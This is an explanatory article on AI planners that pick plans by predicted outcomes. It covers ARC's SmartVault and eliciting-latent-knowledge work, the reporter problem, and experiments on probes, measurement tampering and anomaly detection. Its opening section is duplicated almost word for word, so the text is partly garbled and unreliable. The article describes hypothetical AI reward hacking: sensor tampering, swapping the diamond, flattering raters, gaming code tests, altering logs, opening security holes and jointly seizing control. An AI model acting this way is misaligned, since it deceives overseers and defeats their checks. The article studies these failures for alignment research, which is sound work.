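# AI systems that choose plans by their predicted consequences: the risk of plans no one can evaluate, and whether such systems can be avoided

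## How an AI can be trained on the predicted consequences of its plans

Some AI systems decide what to do by generating many possible plans, forecasting what each would lead to, and carrying out the one whose forecast scores best. Engineers have long controlled machines this way. The method is attractive because people can use it to reach a goal that they would recognise but do not know how to achieve. However, it worries researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. People who judge only the forecast may approve plans they do not understand, and a result can look good in a forecast without being good.

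A much-discussed example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group that Paul Christiano founded. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has many sensors and actuators (mechanisms that move things), and the right combination of movements can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery, and so builds an AI to operate it.

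The AI's core is a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. A person could follow some of these sequences from start to finish, but many others are far too complicated. A person can still watch the predicted video and say whether it looks like a success, with the diamond on its pedestal, or a failure. The developers collect these judgements, train a second model to predict them, and have the AI search for actions whose predicted video would be judged a success.

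### The selection rule

The design has three parts. The *predictor* is a model that forecasts what people will observe if the system carries out a given plan. The *evaluator* scores a predicted or actual result, and can be a person or a model trained on people's judgements to score as they would. *Plan search* is any process that goes through many plans and picks one that scores highly.

Write h for what the camera has shown so far, a for a plan, and o for what the camera might show afterwards. The predictor supplies p(o | h, a), the probability of seeing o given that history and that plan. The evaluator supplies V(o), the learned human rating of o. The rule is then:

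> Choose the plan a that maximises E[V(o)], where o is drawn from p(o | h, a).

E stands for expected value: the average rating over all the videos that might follow, with each video weighted by its probability. Suppose that the vault's AI has three plans to choose from, and that the camera can end up showing the diamond (which people rate 10), an unclear picture (4) or an empty pedestal (0). With invented probabilities, the sums come out like this:

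| Plan | Diamond in view | Picture unclear | Pedestal empty | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 8.20 |
| Lock the door and sound the alarm | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 8.96 |
| A sequence of 4,000 actuator movements | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 9.94 |

The AI carries out the 4,000 movements. Suppose that during them the machinery usually swaps the diamond for a glass copy, so that the real stone stays in the vault only three times in ten. A rater who knew this would rank the plan last. The expected rating is still 9.94, because the probabilities in the table are for what the camera shows, and the predictor correctly forecast that it would show something that looks like a diamond.

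The plan itself enters the rule only through the prediction. Developers could show raters the actions as well and learn a rating V(o, a), but this helps only with plans that the raters can follow. Swapping the stone is one way to get a good picture without a safe diamond. Another is *sensor tampering*, which means changing what the measuring instruments show instead of the thing they are meant to measure, for example by feeding the camera a recording. (Faking a picture may often be easier than stopping a thief, which is why some researchers expect a strong search to favour such plans.)

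Christiano and colleagues deliberately kept the example simple. Their AI commits to a whole sequence of actions at once, whereas a realistic system would act, observe and plan again. They suggest picturing a brute-force search through every option, though a more interesting system might use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible moves by sampling, mostly from the promising branches. They also note that a predictor may have to learn in stages, from increasingly sophisticated plans, before it can forecast what very sophisticated ones will do. They think these complications don't change the basic problem.

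The report takes its title from its proposed remedy, *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report truthfully what it has worked out about the world but does not show in its ordinary output. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the machinery would swap the stone. If the owner could ask whether the real diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest answer, the evaluator could mark the plan down without anybody understanding how the swap works. Training a model to do this is difficult because people can only supply answers in cases they understand, and in those cases a model that has learned to say what a human viewer would believe does just as well as one that has learned to tell the truth.

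### Other kinds of training that can end in the same selection

Developers can leave out the search loop and still get a system that chooses as if it had one. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk at an alignment workshop, Christiano (2023) first applied this point to reinforcement learning. A large neural network proposes actions, and the developers carry them out, measure what happens and decide how much they like what they measured. That judgement is the reward, and they adjust the network so that its proposals earn more of it on average. Christiano thought it plausible that this produces a network that, implicitly or explicitly, considers many possible actions and selects whichever will bring the highest reward.

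He listed other routes, including the explicit loop of the SmartVault and the decision transformer, a network that learns from records of past behaviour labelled with the scores that behaviour earned. The developer then asks the trained network for behaviour that goes with a high score. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it produces plan a is proportional to p(a | h) × p(high score | h, a), which is how common the plan was in the records times how likely it is to score well. Asking for a higher score gives the second factor more influence and brings the result closer to the selection rule above, but a plan that never occurred to anyone in the records stays unlikely. A developer can also distil a slow planner by running it many times and training a network to output its choices directly. The finished network reproduces the planner's decisions without a separate predictor or search procedure.

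Christiano says all of these routes lead to "the same end point", a system whose training favours actions that lead to high reward, where the reward is people's opinion of a measured outcome. I don't think he means that the routes are interchangeable.

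## How an AI can be trained on the predicted consequences of its plans

Some AI systems generate many possible plans, forecast what each would lead to, and carry out the plan whose forecast scores best. Engineers have long controlled machines this way. The method is attractive because nobody needs to know how to reach a goal as long as somebody can recognise it when they see it. But it worries researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. People who judge only the forecast may approve plans they do not understand, and a result can look good in a forecast without being good.

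The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group that Paul Christiano founded, published a much-discussed example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond from thieves. It has a vast number of sensors and actuators (mechanisms that move things), and the right combination of movements can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery, and so builds an AI to do it.

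The AI's core is a model that predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. A person could follow some of these sequences, but many others are far too complicated. Even then, a person can watch the predicted video and judge whether it looks like a success, with the diamond on its pedestal, or a failure. The developers collect these judgements, train a second model to predict them, and have the AI search for actions whose predicted video would get a good judgement.

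### The selection rule

The design has three parts. The *predictor* is a model that forecasts what people will observe if the system carries out a given plan. The *evaluator* scores a predicted or actual result, and can be a person or a model trained on people's judgements to score as they would. *Plan search* is any process that compares many plans and selects one that scores highly.

Write h for what the camera has shown so far, a for a plan, and o for what the camera might show afterwards. The predictor supplies p(o | h, a), the probability of seeing o given that history and that plan. The evaluator supplies V(o), the learned human rating of o. The rule is then:

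> Choose the plan a that maximises E[V(o)], with o drawn from p(o | h, a).

E stands for expected value: the average rating over all the videos that might follow, with each video weighted by its probability. Suppose that the vault's AI has three plans to choose from, and that the camera can end up showing the diamond (which people rate 10), an unclear picture (4) or an empty pedestal (0). With invented probabilities, the sums come out like this:

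| Plan | Diamond in view | Picture unclear | Pedestal empty | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 8.20 |
| Lock the door and sound the alarm | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 8.96 |
| A sequence of 4,000 actuator movements | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 9.94 |

The AI carries out the 4,000 movements. Suppose that somewhere in that sequence the machinery usually swaps the diamond for a glass copy, so that the real diamond stays in the vault only three times in ten. A rater who knew this would rank the plan last. The expected rating is still 9.94, because the probabilities in the table are about what the camera shows, and the predictor correctly forecast that the camera would show something that looks like a diamond.

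The plan itself enters the rule only through the prediction. Developers could show raters the actions as well and learn a rating V(o, a), but this helps only with plans that the raters can follow. Swapping the stone is one way to get a good picture without a safe diamond. Another is *sensor tampering*, which means changing what the measuring instruments show instead of the thing they are meant to measure, for example by feeding the camera a recording. (Faking a picture may often be easier than stopping a thief, which is why some researchers expect a strong search to favour such plans.)

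Christiano and colleagues kept the example deliberately simple. Their AI commits to a whole sequence of actions at once, whereas a realistic system would act, observe the result and plan again. They suggest picturing a brute-force search that tries every sequence, though a more interesting system might use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible moves by sampling mostly from the promising branches. They also note that the predictor may have to learn in stages, working up from simpler plans, before it can predict what very sophisticated ones will do. They think none of these complications changes the basic problem.

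*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is named after its proposed remedy, which is to get a model to report truthfully what it has worked out about the world but its ordinary output does not show. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the machinery would swap the stone. If the owner could ask whether the real diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest answer, the evaluator could give the plan a lower score without anybody understanding how the swap works. Training a model to do this is difficult because people can only supply answers in cases they understand, and in those cases a model that has learned to give the answer a human viewer would believe does as well as one that has learned to give the true answer.

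### Other kinds of training that can end in the same selection

A developer can leave out the search loop and still end up with a system that chooses as if it had one. Christiano (2023), in the workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, made this point first about reinforcement learning. A large neural network proposes actions, and the developers carry them out, measure what happens and decide how much they like what they measured. That judgement is the reward, and the developers adjust the network so that its proposals earn more of it on average. Christiano thought this process could plausibly produce a network that, implicitly or explicitly, considers many possible actions and selects the one that will bring the highest reward.

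The other routes he listed include the explicit loop of the SmartVault and a decision transformer, which is a network that learns from records of past behaviour and the scores it earned. The developer then asks the network for behaviour that goes with a high score. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the network produces plan a is proportional to p(a | h) × p(high score | h, a), which is how common the plan was in the records times how likely it is to score well. The higher the score the developer asks for, the more the second factor matters and the closer the result comes to the selection rule above, although plans unlike anything in the records stay improbable. A developer can also run a slow planner many times and train a network to output its choices directly, which researchers call distilling the planner. The trained network reproduces the decisions of a system that had a predictor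 and a search procedure, but it need not contain either as a separate part.

According to Christiano, all of these routes lead to "the same end point", a system whose training favours actions that bring high reward, where the reward is people's opinion of an outcome they have measured. The routes still differ in ways that matter to developers. An explicit planner produces its chosen plan and the plan's score before anything happens, so a person can at least look at them. With reinforcement learning, developers must execute the actions to find out how good they are, and any planning the network has learned happens inside its weights, where people cannot easily inspect it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a position paper, hypothesises that very capable future networks could learn to plan towards goals they represent internally, and explains why those goals might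 differ from what the developers meant to reward.

*Outcome-based training* is any training that rewards an AI for the results of its actions, regardless of the steps it took. *Process-based training* rewards steps that people judge sensible, regardless of their later results, and its supporters see it as a way to avoid the problem. Christiano expects the pressure to train on outcomes to grow as AI moves into fields that people understand poorly. He remarked that someone selecting an organism looks at how well it does, not at how it makes decisions.

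Training an AI on any score risks *reward hacking*, in which the AI gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Christiano's mildest example is an AI that flatters the person who rates it. If raters run simple tests on code an AI writes, the AI might write code that makes the tests misbehave. It might also change how a system keeps its logs so that the outcome looks better in retrospect, or replace the program engineers use to log in to a server so that they have trouble finding out what went wrong. In the most extreme case, AI systems might jointly take control from people, after which nobody could lower their scores. Christiano called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put the probability of outcomes of this sort at "tens of percent".

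The risk from this kind of training depends a good deal on how far ahead the tasks reach, because gathering resources and power is useful in long tasks. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* revisits risk estimates made two years earlier, including a 20 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe from large amounts of outcome-based reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods.

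### Which systems of 2025 and 2026 plan this way

Robots are the clearest current examples of explicit planning over a learned predictor, or world model. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the common pattern in almost the same terms as the SmartVault. The system proposes actions, uses a video model to generate what would follow from each, and evaluates the resulting videos against an objective.

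*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, 2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of footage of a robot arm, so that it could predict the effects of the arm's movements. The user supplies a photograph of the goal. An encoder turns images into arrays of numbers, and the planner looks for the sequence of movements whose predicted array is closest to the photograph's array. This is the selection rule with V replaced by the negative of that distance, and people rate outcomes only by choosing the photograph. To find a good sequence, the planner draws random sequences from a bell curve, keeps the best, re-centres the curve on those and repeats. The robot carries out only the first movement, then plans again from a new camera image. In two laboratories that contributed no training data, the arm could pick up objects and put them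 down elsewhere.

Other teams use a learned evaluator. In *Cosmos Policy* (2026), researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford University adapted a video model to propose movements, predict the state that would follow each one and estimate how likely that state is to lead to success. The robot executes the proposal with the highest estimate. Compared with acting on the first proposal, this raised the average score by 12.5 points on two hard tasks, collecting scattered candies and putting candy into a ziploc bag, but the robot needed about five seconds of computing for every two seconds of movement. The predictor had learned from successful demonstrations and could fail to predict the gripper slipping off the bag's slider until the researchers also trained it on 648 recorded attempts by robots. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a robot model whose evaluator estimates how many time steps remain until the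 current subtask is complete and selects the proposal with the fewest. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) uses a learned critic to compare the predicted end states two at a time.

Another variant moves the prediction into training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that practised inside a learned model of the video game Minecraft. It later obtained diamonds in the actual game, which it had not interacted with during training. Having learned from predicted consequences, the agent can act without running a new search at every step.

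These systems show that the selection rule works in practice, but their plans are not yet beyond human understanding. Anyone watching can follow them, because the Cosmos robot compares a handful of two-second movements and plans one step ahead, and the planner at Meta limits each movement to about 13 centimetres.

Language models can be trained on outcomes without a separate predictor or an explicit comparison of plans. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained for mathematics and programming by checking its final answers against known results and running its code against prepared tests. The outcome in this training is a correct answer rather than a state of the world. The developers did not use neural networks to judge outcomes or reasoning steps, because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains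 that a model can learn to write steps that look correct to the judge but are not. The DeepSeek model does learn to try an approach, notice an error and change course within one long chain of reasoning. Whether this counts as plan search depends partly on how the term is defined.

### What people may fail to understand

A plan can be incomprehensible in several senses, and the SmartVault story contains all of them. People may be unable to follow the steps, because four thousand actuator movements are too many to trace.

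People may also follow every step of a plan without seeing why the steps work. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts a computer's memory under innocent-looking conditions by exploiting transistor physics that no human understands. An engineer could read each instruction and find nothing odd. They make a similar point with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A more powerful successor might cost far less to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does, in which case scientists would have good predictions but no explanation.

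People may also be unable to tell whether the result is good. In the vault, everybody understands what it means for a diamond to be gone, but they can't tell whether it is gone because they have only the camera to go by. In other cases, the judgement itself can be difficult. Most people could read a one-page tax reform, but economists would still disagree about whether its effects were desirable.

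An *incomprehensible plan* is one whose steps people cannot follow well enough to know why it would produce its predicted result. This is not necessarily a problem. Someone who cannot follow a proof-finding program can still check whether its final answer is right. Christiano similarly said that he would have little idea what was going on in an Amazon warehouse, but he trusts that somebody is steering it towards goals he likes. The problem arises when people can neither follow the plan nor check its result. *Assisted evaluation*, in which people judge an AI's work with the aid of other AI systems, may help, but how much it can help is one of the main points in dispute.

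### The dilemma

Christiano and colleagues considered two other approaches before turning to their own. One was for the owner to install more cameras, have them watch one another and ask the raters to look harder. They thought this sensible but did not want to rely on it. It may fail against a sophisticated enough plan, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is in an unstable position.

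People could also avoid the risk, according to ARC, by doing without systems that "select incomprehensible plans based on predicted consequences". But ARC adds that this way of choosing plans may turn out to be very effective for powerful AI. If so, there may be strong incentives to build such systems, and someone may deploy them despite significant risks and others' best efforts to prevent it.

The argument is conditional. The incentive shrinks if plans that people can follow work nearly as well, and even a strong incentive need not lead to deployment if developers can restrain one another. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to have shown that avoidance would fail. They explain in a footnote that they set it aside because they were studying the worst case, in which AI systems quickly form extremely useful and incomprehensible models of the world, and they wanted to remove the economic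 reason for taking risks even then.

The idea goes back to Christiano's earlier work. By 2018 he was testing his ideas against what he called an unaligned benchmark, an imagined AI with the same parts as the SmartVault's: a model that predicts observations, a reward model that learns from human scores, and a tree search like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. He expected such a system to be very capable but unsafe, and he used it as a standard whose performance safer methods had to approach. The further a safer method falls short, the stronger the competitive pressure on everyone to abandon it and accept the risk. A safer method's *performance cost* is the capability, speed or money a developer gives up by using it. The 2021 report keeps the same standard, seeking a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the benchmark. Its passage on avoidance gives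 no figure for the performance cost of refusing incomprehensible plans.

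## The view that the search finds plans that only look good

Christiano and colleagues think the SmartVault could go wrong because the evaluator scores only the picture and lacks information that the predictor has, not because raters are careless.

Christiano has also described in general terms how this could lead to disaster. Some plans gain influence in ways that the predictor easily detects but people cannot see. For example, an AI might change some configuration files, opening a security hole that nobody recognises, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Later it could use that influence to control what the cameras show. The staged footage can look better than footage of any real future, because a real vault has near misses and the staged footage need not show any. A search for the highest-rated plan would then select the one that produces the staged footage.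 Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain, and said it might take a long time.

The AI does not need a wish to deceive anyone for this to happen. It only has to compare scores.

### Why a stronger search makes this worse

Suppose that a search draws plans at random, that one plan in a million fools the evaluator, and that these plans always score higher than the rest. The search will then select one of these plans whenever it has drawn at least one. The chance of this after n draws is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

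| Plans considered | Chance of selecting a fooling plan |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Every row uses the same predictor and evaluator. A developer who tests the system with 1,000 plans per decision would encounter the problem about once in a thousand decisions, and would probably not notice it even then, because raters misjudge these plans.

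The calculation assumes independent draws, but real planners don't draw independently. If a million proposals are minor variations on a thousand ideas, and the variations on each idea either all fool the evaluator or all fail to, the search has effectively made only a thousand draws, and the chance falls back to 0.1 per cent. But a planner that works towards higher scores can find fooling plans more often than random drawing would. If a little staging already earns a slightly better rating, the planner will move towards more of it, and fooling plans might turn up once in a thousand proposals. The chance of finding at least one in 1,000 proposals would then be 63 per cent.

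The other assumption, that a staged result scores higher than every honest one, matters even more. Suppose instead that ratings stop at 10, that one honest plan in a hundred also gets a 10, and that the system breaks ties at random. Ten million plans would then include about ten fooling plans and 100,000 honest plans with the top score, so the system would select a fooling plan about once in 10,000 decisions. A longer search would barely change that figure.

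Ordinary rating mistakes do not produce the effect either. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The best-scoring plan out of 1,000 has a true value about 2.3 standard deviations above the average plan, and the best-scoring plan out of a million about 3.4. The winner is usually worse than its score suggests, but the longer search still finds a better plan. More search does harm only if rare errors are large enough to outweigh any real difference in merit. Successful staging would be such an error, but a tired rater's slips probably would not.

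### More cameras

The extra cameras that ARC considered would make the evaluator harder to fool. Suppose they expose 99 of every 100 plans that would otherwise fool it. The chance that a search through a million plans picks a plan that fools the evaluator would then fall from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. A search a hundred times larger would bring the chance back to 63 per cent if the remaining deceptive plans still outscored the honest ones.

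Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on cameras because a sophisticated enough plan might still get past them. How strong this objection is depends on whether one shares their interest in the worst case. Someone protecting a real vault from a planner of known strength could reasonably buy the cameras.

They also disliked having to protect the diamond from the security system itself while unable to access the predictor's information about the fraud. This objection applies even if the cameras work, so it is a reason to look for a better design but does not show that the cameras would fail.

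### The reporter

ARC's remedy, eliciting latent knowledge, keeps the powerful search and fixes the evaluator. The developers give the predictor a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call the *reporter*. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer the owner's questions in ordinary language.

To train the reporter, the developers could let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can understand everything that happens. This AI sometimes tampers with the sensors, but only in obvious ways. People answer questions about what happened, and the developers train the reporter to give the same answers. They hope it will still answer correctly when a much stronger AI uses plans that nobody can follow.

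Two very different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor that corresponds to a human idea. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator locates the point that contains the diamond and reports whether it is inside the room. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

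| What the AI does | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the door | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Lets a thief in, in full view | No | "No" | "No" |
| Swaps the diamond for a perfect copy | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters differ only in the third row, where people cannot supply reliable answers, so the honest reporter fits the training data no better than the human simulator. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator even fits the data better, because it reproduces them.

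### Attempts to tell the two reporters apart

Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, a "breaker" describes a possible world in which the method fails, and the builder tries again.

In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the results using what only the operator knows. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get some of these answers wrong. But a reporter could match the labels by simulating an extremely thorough human who checks for each of the hundred software flaws the operator might have exploited. That reporter would still miss an attack through transistor physics that no human understands, and teaching people that physics with the help of AI assistants may take far more resources than training the predictor.

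Other proposals penalise the human simulator for how it works. A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator only needs a kind of dictionary. The breaker's counterexample is a predictor so large and strange that the dictionary is longer than the model of a person, in which case the penalty would favour the simulator.

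A cleverer penalty favors reporters that answer early, relying on the order in which the predictor computes things. If a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen tears much later, the predictor must compute the theft before it can compute what viewers will eventually see. A reporter that answers early should therefore track the theft. But a thief might instead rig the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter could save time by stopping when it finds an argument that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so, and its answer would be wrong.

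The developers could also compare the reporter's answers across similar situations. If two plans are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only where a person could have spotted it, something is wrong. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a bad reporter could learn to give consistent answers too, but they called their argument for this far from watertight.

Every proposal in the game had a counterexample, although several made human simulation harder. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution for the worst case is possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. The counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not that it usually would. Some people who are optimistic about alignment expect that training a reporter on easy questions will be enough to make it honest about hard ones.

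### Why ordinary questions might be enough

Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to answer questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew the facts. It does not have to explain unfamiliar physics or say what a good future would be. If the camera shows happy people going about their day, the owner needs to know whether the people are really there and well. The camera might be pointing at a film, or the people might be robots or trained actors. The reporter would only need to distinguish the normal explanation from all the others, even if it could not describe them.

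That would be enough to guide a powerful AI because, as long as people stay safe and have room to grow wiser, they can leave the hard questions to their future selves. In ARC's sketch, a woman considers the different people she could be in 24 hours, depending on what the AI does. She asks ordinary questions about them, such as whether they have eaten or whether anyone has hurt them, and chooses the one she would most trust to make decisions. That person chooses a successor in the same way, and so on through a long chain. The AI then picks the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like.

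This assumes that the AI can keep people safe without giving up much as it competes with other AIs for resources, and that people make reasonable choices along the way. Small errors in the chain could add up to a bad outcome, but Christiano and colleagues point out that people already depend on such a chain when they make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow.

They admit that subtle manipulation falls outside what their reporter could detect. Suppose the woman watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer selected from a huge number of possibilities for its effect on her. Five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. She has been healthy and well fed throughout, so the reporter would answer every ordinary question truthfully and reassuringly. It could not distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons she does not understand from chance.

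Their tentative remedy is to compare her with the versions of herself who watched other advertisements. She had no strong preference among the advertisements beforehand, and nearly all the other versions see little value in a life spent on paperclips, so the AI should give little weight to the one who disagrees. This comparison could also fail. If most mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, comparing versions of a person across many possible atmospheres would make the sane one the outlier. The AI would need another rule, such as keeping people in conditions like those they are adapted to.

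This is a substantial gap in the remedy. A perfect reporter would detect the glass diamond, but a plan that works by changing what people want might still pass.

### What experiments have found

Researchers cannot yet test a reporter on facts that no human knows, because nobody could check its answers. Instead, they build models that have a piece of knowledge but give answers that conflict with it, and then try to recover that knowledge.

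In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name Bob appeared. In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

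The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. In the hardest test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe can fit the training data by tracking either. This is a small version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

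They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. It therefore recovered about 75 per cent of the difference between those two scores. It recovered 89 per cent when the questions were no harder than those in training. Probes generally recovered more from more capable models.

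Probes that read the model's middle layers tended to track the truth, but those that read later layers sometimes tracked the false answer. Some methods avoid the need for labels by looking for consistency between a statement and its negation. Two of these recovered only 15 and 36 per cent of the difference when the researchers trained them on all the data, including questions that people could not have labelled reliably.

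I think these results are moderately good news for people who expect honest reporters to be easy to train. But the largest model had 12 billion parameters, and all the models had learned the relevant facts from human writing. ARC worries most about models that represent the world in ways people lack words for, and these models had no need to do that.

### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, comes closer to the SmartVault. One of its four sets of test cases consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a list that contains a "Diamond". Three measurements then check the list for a diamond's shine, its hardness and the word "Diamond". In one program the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements come out positive because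 a rock that is just as hard remains and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the contents.

A model learns to predict the measurements in trusted cases, which never involve tampering, and in untrusted cases, which sometimes do. The developers must use the model's knowledge to separate real successes from fake ones without seeing the right answers for the untrusted cases.

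One technique trains a probe to recognise failed tampering, which shows up as disagreement between measurements. If the shine is right but the hardness is wrong, for example, somebody has probably tampered. The technique then uses the probe to check cases where every measurement is positive. This gives the vault's owner another reason to install several cameras, since an attack that fools only some of them supplies examples of tampering.

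The results varied widely between datasets. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the right answers. A second dataset contains stories in which an AI has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor. The disagreement technique did best there but was far from perfect, while the simple baselines barely worked or even favoured the fakes. The disagreement technique also beat the baselines on a very artificial dataset about rewritten texts.

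In the fourth set, the task is to tell whether a piece of code is correct or merely passes its tests. A function meant to add two numbers might return twice the first one and still pass if the tests were 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No technique made significant progress, and Roger and colleagues considered this the only one of their four problems that practitioners were likely to face soon. That is discouraging, but the models predicted the test results rather poorly, so they may not have had the knowledge that the techniques were meant to recover.

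### Asking whether a prediction has the usual cause

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) went on to look for a method that needs no answers from a reporter. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes taking many cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, and finding what in the predictor makes it forecast a diamond. For a new plan, one then checks whether the predictor forecasts a diamond for the same reason.

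The picture of the diamond usually stays the same because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but only because someone matched the fake to the original. Even an atom-for-atom copy would count as an anomaly, because diamonds normally stay the same by being left alone or withstanding small disturbances.

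For this to work, ARC needed a precise definition of an explanation, a way to test whether an explanation covers a new case, and a way to find explanations inside a large network. It thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible. It proposed detecting backdoors as an early test. A researcher trains a model to behave differently when a hidden trigger appears, and a detector has to recognise the inputs that contain the trigger.

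Mallen and colleagues tried a much cruder form of anomaly detection that didn't use explanations. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged new questions whose outputs were far from the usual pattern. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Detection was worse on question sets where the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob. This suggests that the detectors weren't just reacting to an unfamiliar name, although doing so could be enough to score well on this test.

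### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have often used models that withhold information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt. The researchers could recover it either by questioning the model or by examining its internal computations.

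A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), used three families of models that act on a piece of knowledge and deny having it. One kind writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender. Another language model then audits the model by trying to guess the secret. In all three settings, the best techniques revealed the secret by having the model continue an answer that was already begun for it, without examining its internals.

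This is useful to an auditor, but it may not transfer to the SmartVault. These models were trained not to reveal something they could easily put into words. The vault's predictor may never have connected its knowledge with words, and a human simulator would continue the sentence with whatever a person would believe.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to train a second personality inside the model to reveal what the first one leaves out. This personality is meant to draw on the model's internal states directly, whereas an external decoder has to learn to interpret them. *MechELK* (2026), a preprint, describes a method that locates the parts of a model that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, tests whether they affect its behaviour, and then changes the model's activations to bring the knowledge out. The preprint claims success in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's answer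 was wrong or evasive. This figure is hard to assess, because a wrong answer can also come from a model that does not know the right one.

So researchers can often recover knowledge that a model does not express, at least when they already know what they are looking for. I don't think any of these experiments shows which reporter would emerge when people could not check the answers.

### Turner's objection

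Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks that repairing the evaluator is the wrong project. He argues that an AI that aims for high evaluations of its diamond-making plans is pursuing evaluations rather than diamonds, so a plan that fools the evaluator serves its aim perfectly well. The design therefore works against itself, because the planner searches for the evaluator's mistakes while the evaluator has to withstand every plan the search might find. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of equal intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the evaluator was reasonably smarter. He would also give up on a planner that aims to make an honest reporter say that the diamond is in the room.

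He compares two ways a mother might reform a son who neglects his schoolwork. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard itself. The first boy has something to gain from deceiving her. The second boy notices that talking about video games with his friends before class will distract him in maths, so he walks away. He compares a few plans, but he isn't looking for the plan that anyone, including himself, would rate highest.

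Turner does not object to rewarding an AI for good behaviour during training. He thinks reward can shape what an AI cares about without making it care about reward itself.

His critics replied that the mother still has to produce the second boy. She might accidentally raise one who values difficult work for its own sake, takes ever harder courses and gets ever worse grades. In the same way, a trainer who mistakenly rewards a picture of a diamond could end up with an AI that wants pictures of diamonds and pursues them competently. Having such an AI consider only two or three plans doesn't help much, since something must have selected those plans from all the others. The critics also pointed out that an evaluator can have errors as long as the planner cannot exploit them.

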